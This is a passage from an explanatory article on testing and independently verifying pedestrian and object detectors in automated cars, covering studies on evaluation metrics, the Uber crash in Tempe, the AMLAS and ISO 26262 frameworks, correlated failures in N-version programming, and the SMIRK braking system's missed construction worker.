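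Li and Yang collected 258 pairs of real scenarios in which their measure and another one ranked the perception errors differently, and asked ten drivers which error was worse. The drivers agreed with the new measure 82% of the time against NDS, 66% against a precision score that gives nearby objects more weight, and 61% against planner divergence. The choice of measure also affected development decisions. As they trained a detector for 15 rounds, NDS tended to keep rising, but neither their measure nor planner divergence improved significantly after the seventh, and the final version scored worse on both than some earlier versions.

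The formula's weakness is that it measures how strongly an error shifts the planner's preference, not how much harm the error causes. If the cone is really in the car's path and the detector places it at the side, the impact is again −10. If the cone were a child and the −10 were −1,000, both errors would have an impact of −1,000, although one causes needless hard braking and the other kills someone.

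Planning measures also reflect the planner's faults. Li and Yang acknowledge that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner, and that engineers have to verify the planner first. In one test, a car that needed 30 metres to stop approached a stationary vehicle. Their measure rated a miss at 30 metres as worse than one at 20, because at 20 metres the car would crash even if it detected the vehicle. Detection at 20 metres would still reduce the impact speed, but the measure doesn't count that benefit if the planner ignores impact speed.

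### Do better detectors crash less?

Drivers' opinions are an indirect test of a measure. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) used collisions instead, in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight designs of lidar detector in the CARLA simulator and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. Each drove the same 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, with the same tracker and planner. They then calculated how closely each measure tracked the number of collisions:

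| Measure | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, nearby objects weighted more | 0.96 |
| NDS | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.77 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.65 |

Ordinary detection scores did well, and the two planning measures did worse. The planning measures were simple distances between planned paths, so the result doesn't directly count against planner divergence or Li and Yang's measure. The sample of 16 detectors is also small. Even if all 16 count as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.97 for average precision and 0.44 to 0.92 for the average change in path.

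This is compatible with the finding by Sadeghi and colleagues that vehicles crash more when their detectors miss more objects. Their comparison covered detectors of very different quality, including half-trained ones, and a vehicle can be unsafe even with the best of them. Schreier and colleagues calculated the scores on the same drives in which they counted the collisions. A developer's test set comes from other drives, so its scores would probably predict collisions less well.

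### Recorded images and driving

In a test on recorded images, the next frame is the same whatever the software does, but when the software drives, each decision affects what the camera records next.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of test in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They used 90 scenarios in a commercial simulator and three neural networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands, without an object list. On recorded images, a network passed if its average steering error was less than 2.5 degrees. When it drove, it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

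| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed on images only | Passed driving only | Verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the network passed the test on recorded images but then left its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating. They chose the 2.5-degree limit because a car at 30 km/h covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, and a 2.5-degree error in direction over that distance moves it about 1 metre sideways (22.5 × tan 2.5°). But a steady 1-degree error also moves the car 1 metre sideways over 57 metres. In one scenario the error on the recorded images never reached 1 degree, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

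The disagreement is so large partly because these networks performed poorly. They were trained on a single recorded video and failed at least 80% of the driving tests, which included rain and snow.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and reached a different conclusion. They suspected that averaging over a whole drive had hidden the errors. If a network is wrong by half a degree for 57 seconds and by 10 degrees for the last 3, its average error is just under 1 degree, so it passes. The recorded images also came from an autopilot that stayed in its lane, so they didn't include the views from the networks' own cars as they drifted out of the lane.

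Stocco and colleagues therefore looked only at the 3 seconds before each failure, using images from the failing drive itself. As the correct steering angle for each image, they used the angle from the most similar image in the training data. They tested two of the three networks, retrained for a small radio-controlled car, on an 11-metre track and in a simulated copy of it. For each network, they compared 18 normal drives with 18 that failed after effects such as fog or blur were added to the images. The two kinds of test now agreed in 94% and 100% of cases in the simulator, and in 83% and 86% on the real track. When they averaged over whole drives in the simulator, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, the image test again missed many failures.

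So the errors that lead to a failure are visible in individual images if engineers examine the right seconds. But Stocco and colleagues knew which seconds to examine only because the car had already driven and failed. Their result is a good reason to check the worst few seconds of a recording as well as its average, but it doesn't justify skipping the driving test. Ul Haq and colleagues had also tried to find conditions, such as straight roads, in which the image test would be enough. None of their rules predicted agreement between the image and driving tests with more than 71% accuracy.

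Both studies tested networks that steer, so every output directly moved the car. An object detector's errors affect the next frame only through the planner, for instance when the detector misses a pedestrian and the car brakes late and ends up closer. Errors may therefore accumulate more slowly with a detector, but neither study measured this.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car on an automated drive in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had registered her 5.6 seconds earlier, when it was about 110 metres away. Investigators from the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed from the car's records what the software did in those seconds:

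| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
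| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. An object classified as unknown had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it continually classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

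At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that she would be in its path and that steering would no longer work. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second in such cases while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator had been watching a television show on her phone. The car then began to slow only gently, because its design did not allow full braking when a collision was unavoidable. It hit the pedestrian at about 39 miles per hour.

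Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, stopping from 44 miles per hour takes about 41 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. It had detected the pedestrian 3.5 seconds before it had to start braking.

A score that counted only whether the software had registered an object would have been high in this case. A score for each class would have shown that the software had missed a pedestrian, but not that the changes of class were erasing the record of her movement. That fault lay in the connection between perception and path prediction, so a test of either part alone could easily have missed it.

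Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake fully even when it can't avoid a collision. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported. That prediction covers only one case, which the developers already knew about. The NTSB also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its inadequate safety culture, so better software would have fixed only part of the problem.

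### Errors that do no harm

The rest of the system can also make up for a detector's mistakes. The tracker in the experiments by Sadeghi and colleagues keeps tracking an object for a second after its last detection. If a pedestrian is already walking across the road at 1.4 metres per second and the detector misses five frames in a row, the tracker moves the pedestrian's estimated position forward by 0.7 metres. As long as the person keeps walking at the same speed, the car has almost the same information as before.

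Hoss notes that when a lorry hides a cyclist from the cameras, radar may still detect the cyclist through the gap underneath. Even if every sensor misses the cyclist, a cautious planner may slow the car in case someone is there. The miss then lowers recall, but the car behaves as safely as if it had detected the cyclist.

However, a car that brakes for every weak detection will often brake unnecessarily, which can endanger the traffic behind it. Uber tried to solve this problem with its one-second delay.

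### What detection scores are still good for

Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate detection scores for one detector from recorded data, but three days to test it on their 36 simulated routes. A team can therefore use scores to discard weak candidates and catch a new version that has become worse, and save driving tests for the remaining detectors.

Examining the perception output also helps to locate a fault. A car that stops just short of a dummy on a test track passes, whether the detector detected the dummy at 60 metres and the planner braked late, or the detector detected it only at the last moment. Hoss and colleagues cite a US government testing framework that recommends examining the perception output for this reason. Unlike the car's path alone, that output can show how far away the system detects obstacles and whether it gets their class, position and size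 right.

The most useful component results for checking a vehicle-level requirement are those that the rest of the system depends on directly, such as the distance at which the tracker first confirms a pedestrian, the longest gap in tracking after that, and how often the pedestrian's assigned class changes. Engineers can compare the confirmation distance and the longest gap with the car's stopping distance. In Tempe, the frequency of class changes would have drawn attention to the fault, but only for someone who knew how the software responded to them.

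## What makes verification independent, and what can it miss?

In independent verification, people who did not build the detector test the finished model against its safety requirements, using data the developers have never seen. This can prevent the inflated scores that come from leaked data and repeated testing. It helps less with faulty labels and unfamiliar roads, because the testers may rely on the same cameras, labels and assumptions as the developers.

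### AMLAS, from hazard to road

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a public method from the University of York. It helps engineers build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, walk through it for a detector of stop signs. Their example is an illustration and has no measured results. The method has six stages:

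1. Engineers work out what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe. They start from how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, and arrive at three requirements. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
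2. They translate these into requirements on the model, here an mAP of at least 0.90, which must hold over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
3. They specify, collect and check the data. The images in the example come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to remove the signs that British roads don't have.
4. The developers train many candidate models, compare them on internal test data and choose one, keeping a log of their decisions.
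5. Verifiers test the chosen model on the hidden data.
6. Engineers install the model on the car's own computer, which may store its parameters less precisely, repeat the verification tests there, and monitor the model in service.

Translating vehicle requirements into model requirements is easy to get wrong. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of frames, misses it in the other 10% at every confidence threshold, and raises no false alarms. Its average precision is exactly 0.90, so it meets the mAP requirement. But the vehicle requirement allows it to miss the sign in only 5% of frames. A verifier who tests only the mAP will pass it, however good the hidden data are. AMLAS has a separate activity for validating the requirements, by expert review or in simulation, and an error like this has to be found there.

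### The handover to the verifiers

Developers repeat training and internal testing many times before they hand a model to the verifiers. AMLAS then requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement. In the stop-sign example, the 1.2-metre requirement needs its own test because IoU compares boxes in the image and doesn't measure distance on the road. The requirement to cope with bad conditions takes much more testing, because its six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some, such as sun glare in the dark, will never occur. Testing 100 signs in each combination would take 172,800 signs. A detector with a true recall of 0.93 in every combination would still score below 0.90 by chance in about 9% of them, or 157. The verifiers therefore have to decide in advance which combinations matter and how many chance failures they expect.

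Verification can also use mathematical proof. For a given image, some methods can prove that no amount of simulated fog below a certain density will change the detector's answer. The proof covers every density below that limit, which testing can't do, but it holds only for the images the verifiers checked. Paterson and colleagues note that these methods don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. The proven property also has to be relevant to driving. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson point out that engineers learn more about a driverless car from robustness to weather than from robustness to image contrast.

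The verifiers must also keep a log of what they tested, why, and how they kept the data away from the developers, so that an assessor can check their claim of independence. For driving data, a useful log would include the date and GPS track of every drive.

AMLAS asks for more independent verification when the model is more critical. The starting point is separate data, and a more critical model may also need verifiers from another team or organisation. Hawkins and colleagues leave it to the user to decide how critical a model must be to need separate verifiers.

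### Fixing the samples instead of the weakness

Hiding the verification data from developers matters most after a model fails. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who see the failing samples can train the model to handle those samples without fixing the wider weakness.

Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians under umbrellas (the figures here are invented). The verification set contains 50 such pedestrians, and the detector misses 20. If the developers receive those 20 images, they can train on them until the detector finds all 50, while it still misses 35% of pedestrians under umbrellas on the road. This can happen without cheating, because developers who study the 20 images will look for what they have in common, and that may be one badly lit crossing where the verifiers happened to film.

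The verifiers can instead describe the weakness and keep the images. The developers then collect their own pictures of people under umbrellas and retrain the detector, and the verifiers test it on people who don't appear in either team's earlier images. This slows debugging, because the developers can't look at the frames where the detector failed. The verifiers may also describe the weakness wrongly, for example by blaming umbrellas when the cause is the dim light on rainy days. A reasonable compromise is to release a few of the failing images and permanently remove them from the verification set.

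### Separate data, people, money and tools

A company can separate its verifiers from its developers in some respects and leave them entangled in others.

Verification data are independent when the images come from different drives and streets than the development data, and preferably from different annotators. A separate verification department doesn't guarantee this if it draws on the same pool of recordings as the development department. Its staff may not notice the leakage either, since the verification engineers whom Babu and colleagues interviewed hadn't come across leakage in their daily work.

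A separate verification team has a different aim from the developers, who collect data to make the model succeed. Hawkins and colleagues want the team collecting verification data to look for realistic ways the model may fail. Developers also tend to test for problems they have already thought of, which they have probably fixed.

Who verifiers report to and who pays them can affect what they do with a bad result. Someone who reports to the manager responsible for the launch date has a reason to pass a doubtful model. An outside firm can have the same reason if the developer chose it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which deals with AI in general, proposes that a selection committee assign the verifier and that an independent fund pay it as it reaches set milestones. It also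 proposes separating the bodies that write the rules from those that apply them, and treating the verifier's findings as evidence for others to act on instead of as a verdict.

Shared tools are the easiest source of dependence to overlook. If the verifiers use the developers' scoring software, they also adopt the choices built into it about which boxes match and which misses count. For example, if the software skips every pedestrian less than 40 pixels high, both teams will report the same inflated recall. Writing a second scoring program from the same written rules takes little work, and comparing the two programs' results on one set of detections would expose many such choices.

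### What the grades in ISO 26262 apply to

ISO 26262 has a scale for independence. It applies to what the standard calls confirmation measures, which are checks on a project's safety work. The required grade rises with the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a rating of how much risk the system has to control. These are the grades, as given in 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a trade article translated from Chinese:

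| Grade | Who does the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is only advisable, but whoever does it must not be the author of the work |
| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | Someone from a different team, who reports to a different direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and the authority to release the product |

Even I3 doesn't require an outside company. A separate department of the same carmaker is enough, as long as the managers who want the product released don't control that department's budget or decisions.

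The grades don't cover testing of the product itself. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares ISO 26262 with DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware. It finds that ISO 26262 requires independence only in confirmation measures, and rates ISO 26262's verification as less rigorous than DO-254's partly for that reason. The comparison is about microcontrollers and predates the current edition of ISO 26262 by some months. Still, a reader who learns that a project met grade I3 should ask whether the independent people tested the detector or only checked the paperwork.

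Three activities count as confirmation measures. A confirmation review examines documents such as the hazard analysis and the safety case. A functional safety audit examines the company's processes. A functional safety assessment evaluates whether the system achieves safety. According to 42how, the review and the audit check only that engineers developed the safety measures as the standard requires, while the assessment also covers whether they are suitable and effective.

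An outside firm can carry out any of these, so readers can learn very little from the word "audit" in a developer's announcement. A process audit might establish that the company keeps its test data separate and investigates every failure. That is useful evidence of how the company works, but it doesn't measure how many pedestrians the detector misses. To measure that, auditors would have to do more than read the developer's own test report. They would have to choose the test cases, or at least draw them at random from recordings that the developers haven't used, run a named version of the software, and score the output themselves.

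ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), also leaves out much of what can go wrong in perception. Its scope covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and excludes nominal performance. It therefore covers a broken camera, but generally not a detector that works as its developers built it and still misses a pedestrian in fog. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronics industry association, calls compliance with ISO 26262 necessary but not generally sufficient for product safety. Other standards deal with the limits of working systems.

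### Finding failures and counting them

Paterson and colleagues write that verification data needn't be balanced or complete, and will tend to over-represent the cases likely to cause trouble. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting miss rate shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the miss rate on the road.

In an invented example, verifiers test a detector on 1,000 encounters drawn at random from ordinary driving and 1,000 chosen because they are hard. It misses 10 of the random encounters and 150 of the hard ones. The combined miss rate of 8% doesn't estimate the rate on real roads, because half the encounters were chosen for being hard. The random sample alone puts the miss rate in ordinary driving at 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The hard set provides failures to study, and 90 of its 150 misses are people in fog with headlights behind them.

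To learn how much this weakness matters, the verifiers need to know how common the condition is and how often the detector fails in it. Recordings of ordinary driving might show that 0.2% of encounters happen in fog against headlights. To estimate the miss rate, the verifiers need a new random sample of such encounters, because they chose the worst fog they could find for the hard set. If the detector misses 60 of 300 encounters in the new sample, the weakness causes misses in 0.2% × 20% = 0.04% of all encounters, or 1 in 2,500. The original random sample would have contained about two encounters of this kind, too few to reveal the problem.

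The verifiers should keep the two sets apart, report them separately, and use the failures in the hard set to decide what to sample next. They can't easily combine the sets with importance sampling, because they usually don't know the right weights for hand-picked scenes.

The pass mark also needs to name the test conditions, because a recall of 0.93 is a much better result on the hard set than on the random one. If the requirement gives only a number, the developer can argue afterwards for whichever set the model scores higher on.

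### How long hidden data last

A verification set, like an internal test set, becomes a less reliable measure of performance with repeated use, because developers can tune the system to the results. This happens faster when the verifiers report more detail. Developers learn little from a single pass or fail, but if they receive scores on 200 slices of the data, they can try to improve each one.

The obvious remedy is to test each major release on fresh data. Suppose the verifiers hold 60,000 encounters, sealed in six batches of 10,000. They use one batch to test each release, then give it to the developers, who can train on it or keep it to check that old faults don't return. With two releases a year, the batches last three years. The last batch is out of date by then, so the verifiers have to keep recording.

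Dividing the data into batches loosens the upper bound that each test can put on the rate of dangerous misses. By the rule of three, 60,000 encounters without a dangerous miss would put that bound at 1 in 20,000, while one batch of 10,000 can only put it at about 1 in 3,300. A team that can't use a new batch for every update could reuse one for minor updates and report only whether the model passed. This is safer for the overall score than for small slices, such as children at night, which become unreliable after less reuse and are also the most expensive to replace.

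### Twenty-seven programs with shared faults

New data and new people help only to the extent that the new people don't make the same mistakes as the original team. The classic evidence on this comes from ordinary software. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed making critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote. They calculated the benefit by assuming that programs written by separate teams fail independently.

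Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that a shared set wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had reason to trust.

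Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Even programs written at different universities failed on the same cases. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on every one of those cases too. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Several students, for example, tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make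 mistakes in the same places. When asked which parts were most difficult, the students had named much the same ones.

Critics objected that a more disciplined way of writing the programs would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had used a method close to the critics' own and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. They acknowledge that their own experiment is limited to one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers.

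Voting among programs also helped more than the result's reputation suggests. According to figures in the reply, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the published rates, the vote would have failed on about 1.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of 69 programs in three languages, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for three, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson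 hadn't blamed the specification for the shared failures in their experiment.

### Why two teams overlook the same hazard

The same pattern can appear when two teams draw up lists of what might confuse a pedestrian detector. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a team overlooks a given hazard. If two teams work separately but find the same hazards difficult, the chance that both overlook one is, on average,

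$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=(\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

Because some hazards are harder to think of than others, two teams are more likely to overlook the same ones, and the variance measures by how much. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and any team has a 1% chance of overlooking each of 90 easy ones and a 50% chance of overlooking each of ten hard ones. One team will overlook 5.9 hazards on average. Two teams working independently will both overlook an average of 2.5, nearly all of them hard. That is seven times the 0.35 they would both overlook if every hazard were equally hard and each team still overlooked 5.9 on average. A second team is still worth having because it reduces the average number of hazards that nobody thinks of from 5.9 to 2.5.

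Verifiers may do better than this, because their task differs from the developers' and they deliberately look for failures. But Knight and Leveson's reply cites a study of eight program versions in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that people who create test data are prone to the same errors as the people who write the programs.

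In perception, shared mistakes can also have physical causes. A person in dark clothes at the edge of the headlights is hard for both the detector and a human annotator to see. If the annotator works from the same camera image and also misses the person, the detector's error does not appear in the test results. Replacing the annotator with a second neural network may not help much. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with loss functions meant to make their errors independent, but the errors stayed correlated.

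Knight and Leveson recommended following hardware designers, who deliberately look for causes that could defeat several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs different. For a pedestrian test, verifiers could label the scene using a lidar or a better camera that the production car doesn't have. They could also run each recording backwards, so that an annotator can spot a pedestrian who is obvious at 10 metres and follow them back to the frames where they were invisible at 60. Neither method helps with a hazard that no one set out to film, which is one reason records from the road remain necessary.

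### Access and expertise

More independent verifiers tend to know less about the system. An outside laboratory may not understand which outputs the planner uses, or may set up the detector wrongly and report failures that wouldn't occur in the car. It may also lack suitable data, because the recordings have to come from the sensors that the production car will carry, and the developer usually owns those recordings. If the laboratory used its own camera instead, the results would reflect both the detector's weaknesses and the effect of an unfamiliar sensor.

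Verifiers can borrow a car from the developer and still control the test. They choose the routes, ride along, and keep the recordings and labels. The developer explains the interfaces and uses a few practice recordings to check that the software runs correctly. The verifiers then run the software on the hidden set themselves. The developer can dispute a result, but the verifiers remove each disputed recording from the hidden set once the developer's engineers have seen it.

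A separate department inside the company is often better at finding technical faults, because it has the source code, the fleet and people who know the system, but an outside verifier is better placed to report those faults when the company would prefer to launch. For a highly critical detector, the department could do most of the testing, and an outside verifier could repeat a random part of it on data the verifier chooses. If the two results differ by more than expected by chance, someone has to explain why before the release.

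## What did independent verification find in one pedestrian braking system?

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish companies and researchers built to study how to assure machine learning in cars. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS from the first requirements to tests of the complete system. They published the code, the data and the results of both internal testing and independent verification. SMIRK runs only in a commercial simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, warns against using it in a real vehicle.

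The project reported that SMIRK met its requirements in both rounds of testing. But it missed pedestrians within 50 metres of the car about ten times as often on the verification data as on the internal test data. Almost all of the extra misses were of one simulated construction worker, whom a filter for unfamiliar objects had rejected.

### From radar echo to braking

SMIRK's operational design domain is very narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The system works in four steps:

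1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If this is under 4 seconds, the software takes the latest camera image.
2. A detector called YOLOv5s looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. If it finds one, the filter checks whether the object resembles the training data. A few simple rules then check that the result is physically plausible (pedestrians don't fly, for example).
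4. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes with full force.

The filter is there because braking for a traffic cone can also kill someone. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can do almost nothing about an unwanted emergency stop. The limits accordingly allow SMIRK to miss pedestrians in up to 7% of images within 50 metres, but to raise false alarms in only 0.1% of images within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues adapted many of their requirements from the pedestrian detector described in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020).

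### How the filter recognises unfamiliar objects

Engineers call this kind of filter out-of-distribution detection. SMIRK's version is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. The network has to describe each picture with only 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original amount of data. It learns to do this well for pictures like those in its training data, and usually does it worse for others. With $d$ pixel values $x_i$ in the original and $x'_i$ in the rebuilt picture, the reconstruction error is

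$$e=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

SMIRK rejects the object if $e$ is above 0.004. The developers chose this threshold on a held-back part of the development data, so that SMIRK would reject roughly as many pictures as showed something other than a pedestrian.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone by the road changed too little of the image to affect the reconstruction error much. Cropping the image to the detected object and stretching the crop to a standard shape worked better. At very close range, the filter still couldn't reliably tell a cylinder from a pedestrian. The developers attributed this to a shortage of close-up training images and switched the filter off for objects less than 10 metres away.

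A high reconstruction error only means that an image is unlike the training images. A cone may have a high error because it isn't a person, but so may a person dressed unlike anyone in the training data. The car should brake only for the person, but the filter treats both the same way. Once SMIRK's filter has rejected an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later images show.

### Eight figures in three datasets

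The simulator's catalogue has eight human figures, and the project gave each figure to only one dataset:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | cylinder |
| Internal test data | woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | sphere, cone |
| Verification data | woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

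Each simulated figure went through the same 616 scripted scenarios, crossing the road from the left or right at various speeds, angles and distances, or moving along the road towards or away from the car. The car stood still while its camera took ten images a second, producing 139,526 images for the internal test and 208,884 for verification. The simulator records exactly where each figure is, so the labels have none of the errors that human annotators make.

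The company Semcon led development of the model, with support from RISE. Engineers from another company, Infotiv, led the verification. They had taken no part in building the model, and the developers had not used the verification data.

### The results with and without the filter

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test, detector alone | Internal test, with filter | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with filter |
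|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages are shares of images, except in the last row, where they are shares of all runs of five consecutive images. The first row understates the detector's performance because the total includes images with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96%.

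The detector alone failed the false-alarm requirement on both datasets, so SMIRK needed the filter to meet it. The developers had set the detector's confidence threshold to give false alarms in 0.1% of images on their held-back development data, where the only shape was a cylinder. Cones and spheres in the internal test data raised that rate to 0.42%.

On the internal test data, the filter seemed to have almost no downside. Within 80 metres, it removed 431 false alarms and added 20 misses. On the verification data, it removed 307 false alarms and added 2,762 misses, about nine for every false alarm removed.

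Without the filter, the detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians within 50 metres on the verification data than on the internal test data. This comparison gives no sign that the developers had tuned the detector to their internal test images.

Borg and colleagues give two different limits for repeated misses. They first require that in 99% of five-frame sequences, a pedestrian is missed in no more than one frame (20%), which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. They use a limit of 3% in their results tables and don't explain the difference. The internal result of 0.24% meets both limits, but the verification result of 2.3% meets only the 3% limit.

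### One construction worker

The published results by type of pedestrian show where the extra misses came from. These are the numbers of missed images at all distances:

| Pedestrians | Internal test, detector alone | Internal test, with filter | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 99 | 109 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 91 | 102 | 74 | 87 |
| Children | none in the data | none in the data | 4,126 | 4,329 |

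The "men" in the verification data are all one figure, the construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 (92%) of the 2,762 misses that the filter added. His work clothes are the likely reason, because the autoencoder had trained only on people in casual and business dress.

The system missed the child more often in total, but 4,035 of those misses were at more than 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply and a child fills only a few pixels. The filter added only 203 misses.

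All of the filter's extra misses were within 50 metres, because it removed 2,762 hits in that range and the same number within 80 metres. A distant figure probably has too little visible detail to look unfamiliar. The paper gives the total number of misses within 50 metres as both 2,927 and 2,972. The first is correct, since the detector alone missed 165 pedestrians in that range (165 + 2,762). The second is the total within 80 metres (210 + 2,762).

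Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome slice and check separately that the child meets the limits, with a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. They do not discuss the construction worker. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, 249 were of the child and at most 87 of the woman, which leaves at least 2,591 of the worker. Each pedestrian appears in about a third of the 92,592 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 8.4% of his images, above the 7% limit.

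The results for the worker also exceed the looser limit on repeated misses. In total, 3,499 windows had two or more misses. The woman and child were missed at most 381 times within 80 metres. Each miss falls in at most five windows, and a window needs two misses to count, so those misses can explain at most about 950 of the 3,499 windows. The rest are the worker's and make up at least 5% of his windows.

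The numerical limits apply to all pedestrians together, so these results don't formally break them. But SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and Borg and colleagues supported this requirement by comparing slices. On that evidence, SMIRK with its filter did not meet the requirement for people dressed like the construction worker.

### Misses in a row

The extra misses were clustered. If they had been isolated, hardly any window would have contained two. A run of $L$ consecutive misses affects $L+2$ five-frame windows, and the filter added 2,762 misses and 3,298 affected windows. If all the misses came in separate, unbroken runs, there would have been about 270 of them, averaging ten frames, or one second, each. This estimate is rough because real runs may have gaps.

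At 70 km/h, a car covers 19 metres in one second. SMIRK's rule that a rejected object stays rejected could make the loss much longer, because a single rejected image before braking begins would make the car ignore the pedestrian for the rest of the approach. The published totals don't show whether the extra misses came from a small or large share of the worker's 616 scenarios.

SMIRK's designers relied on the driver still being there to brake. But a driver-assistance system that works for people in office clothes and often fails for road workers does little to protect those workers, whose jobs put them in the road.

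### The driving tests

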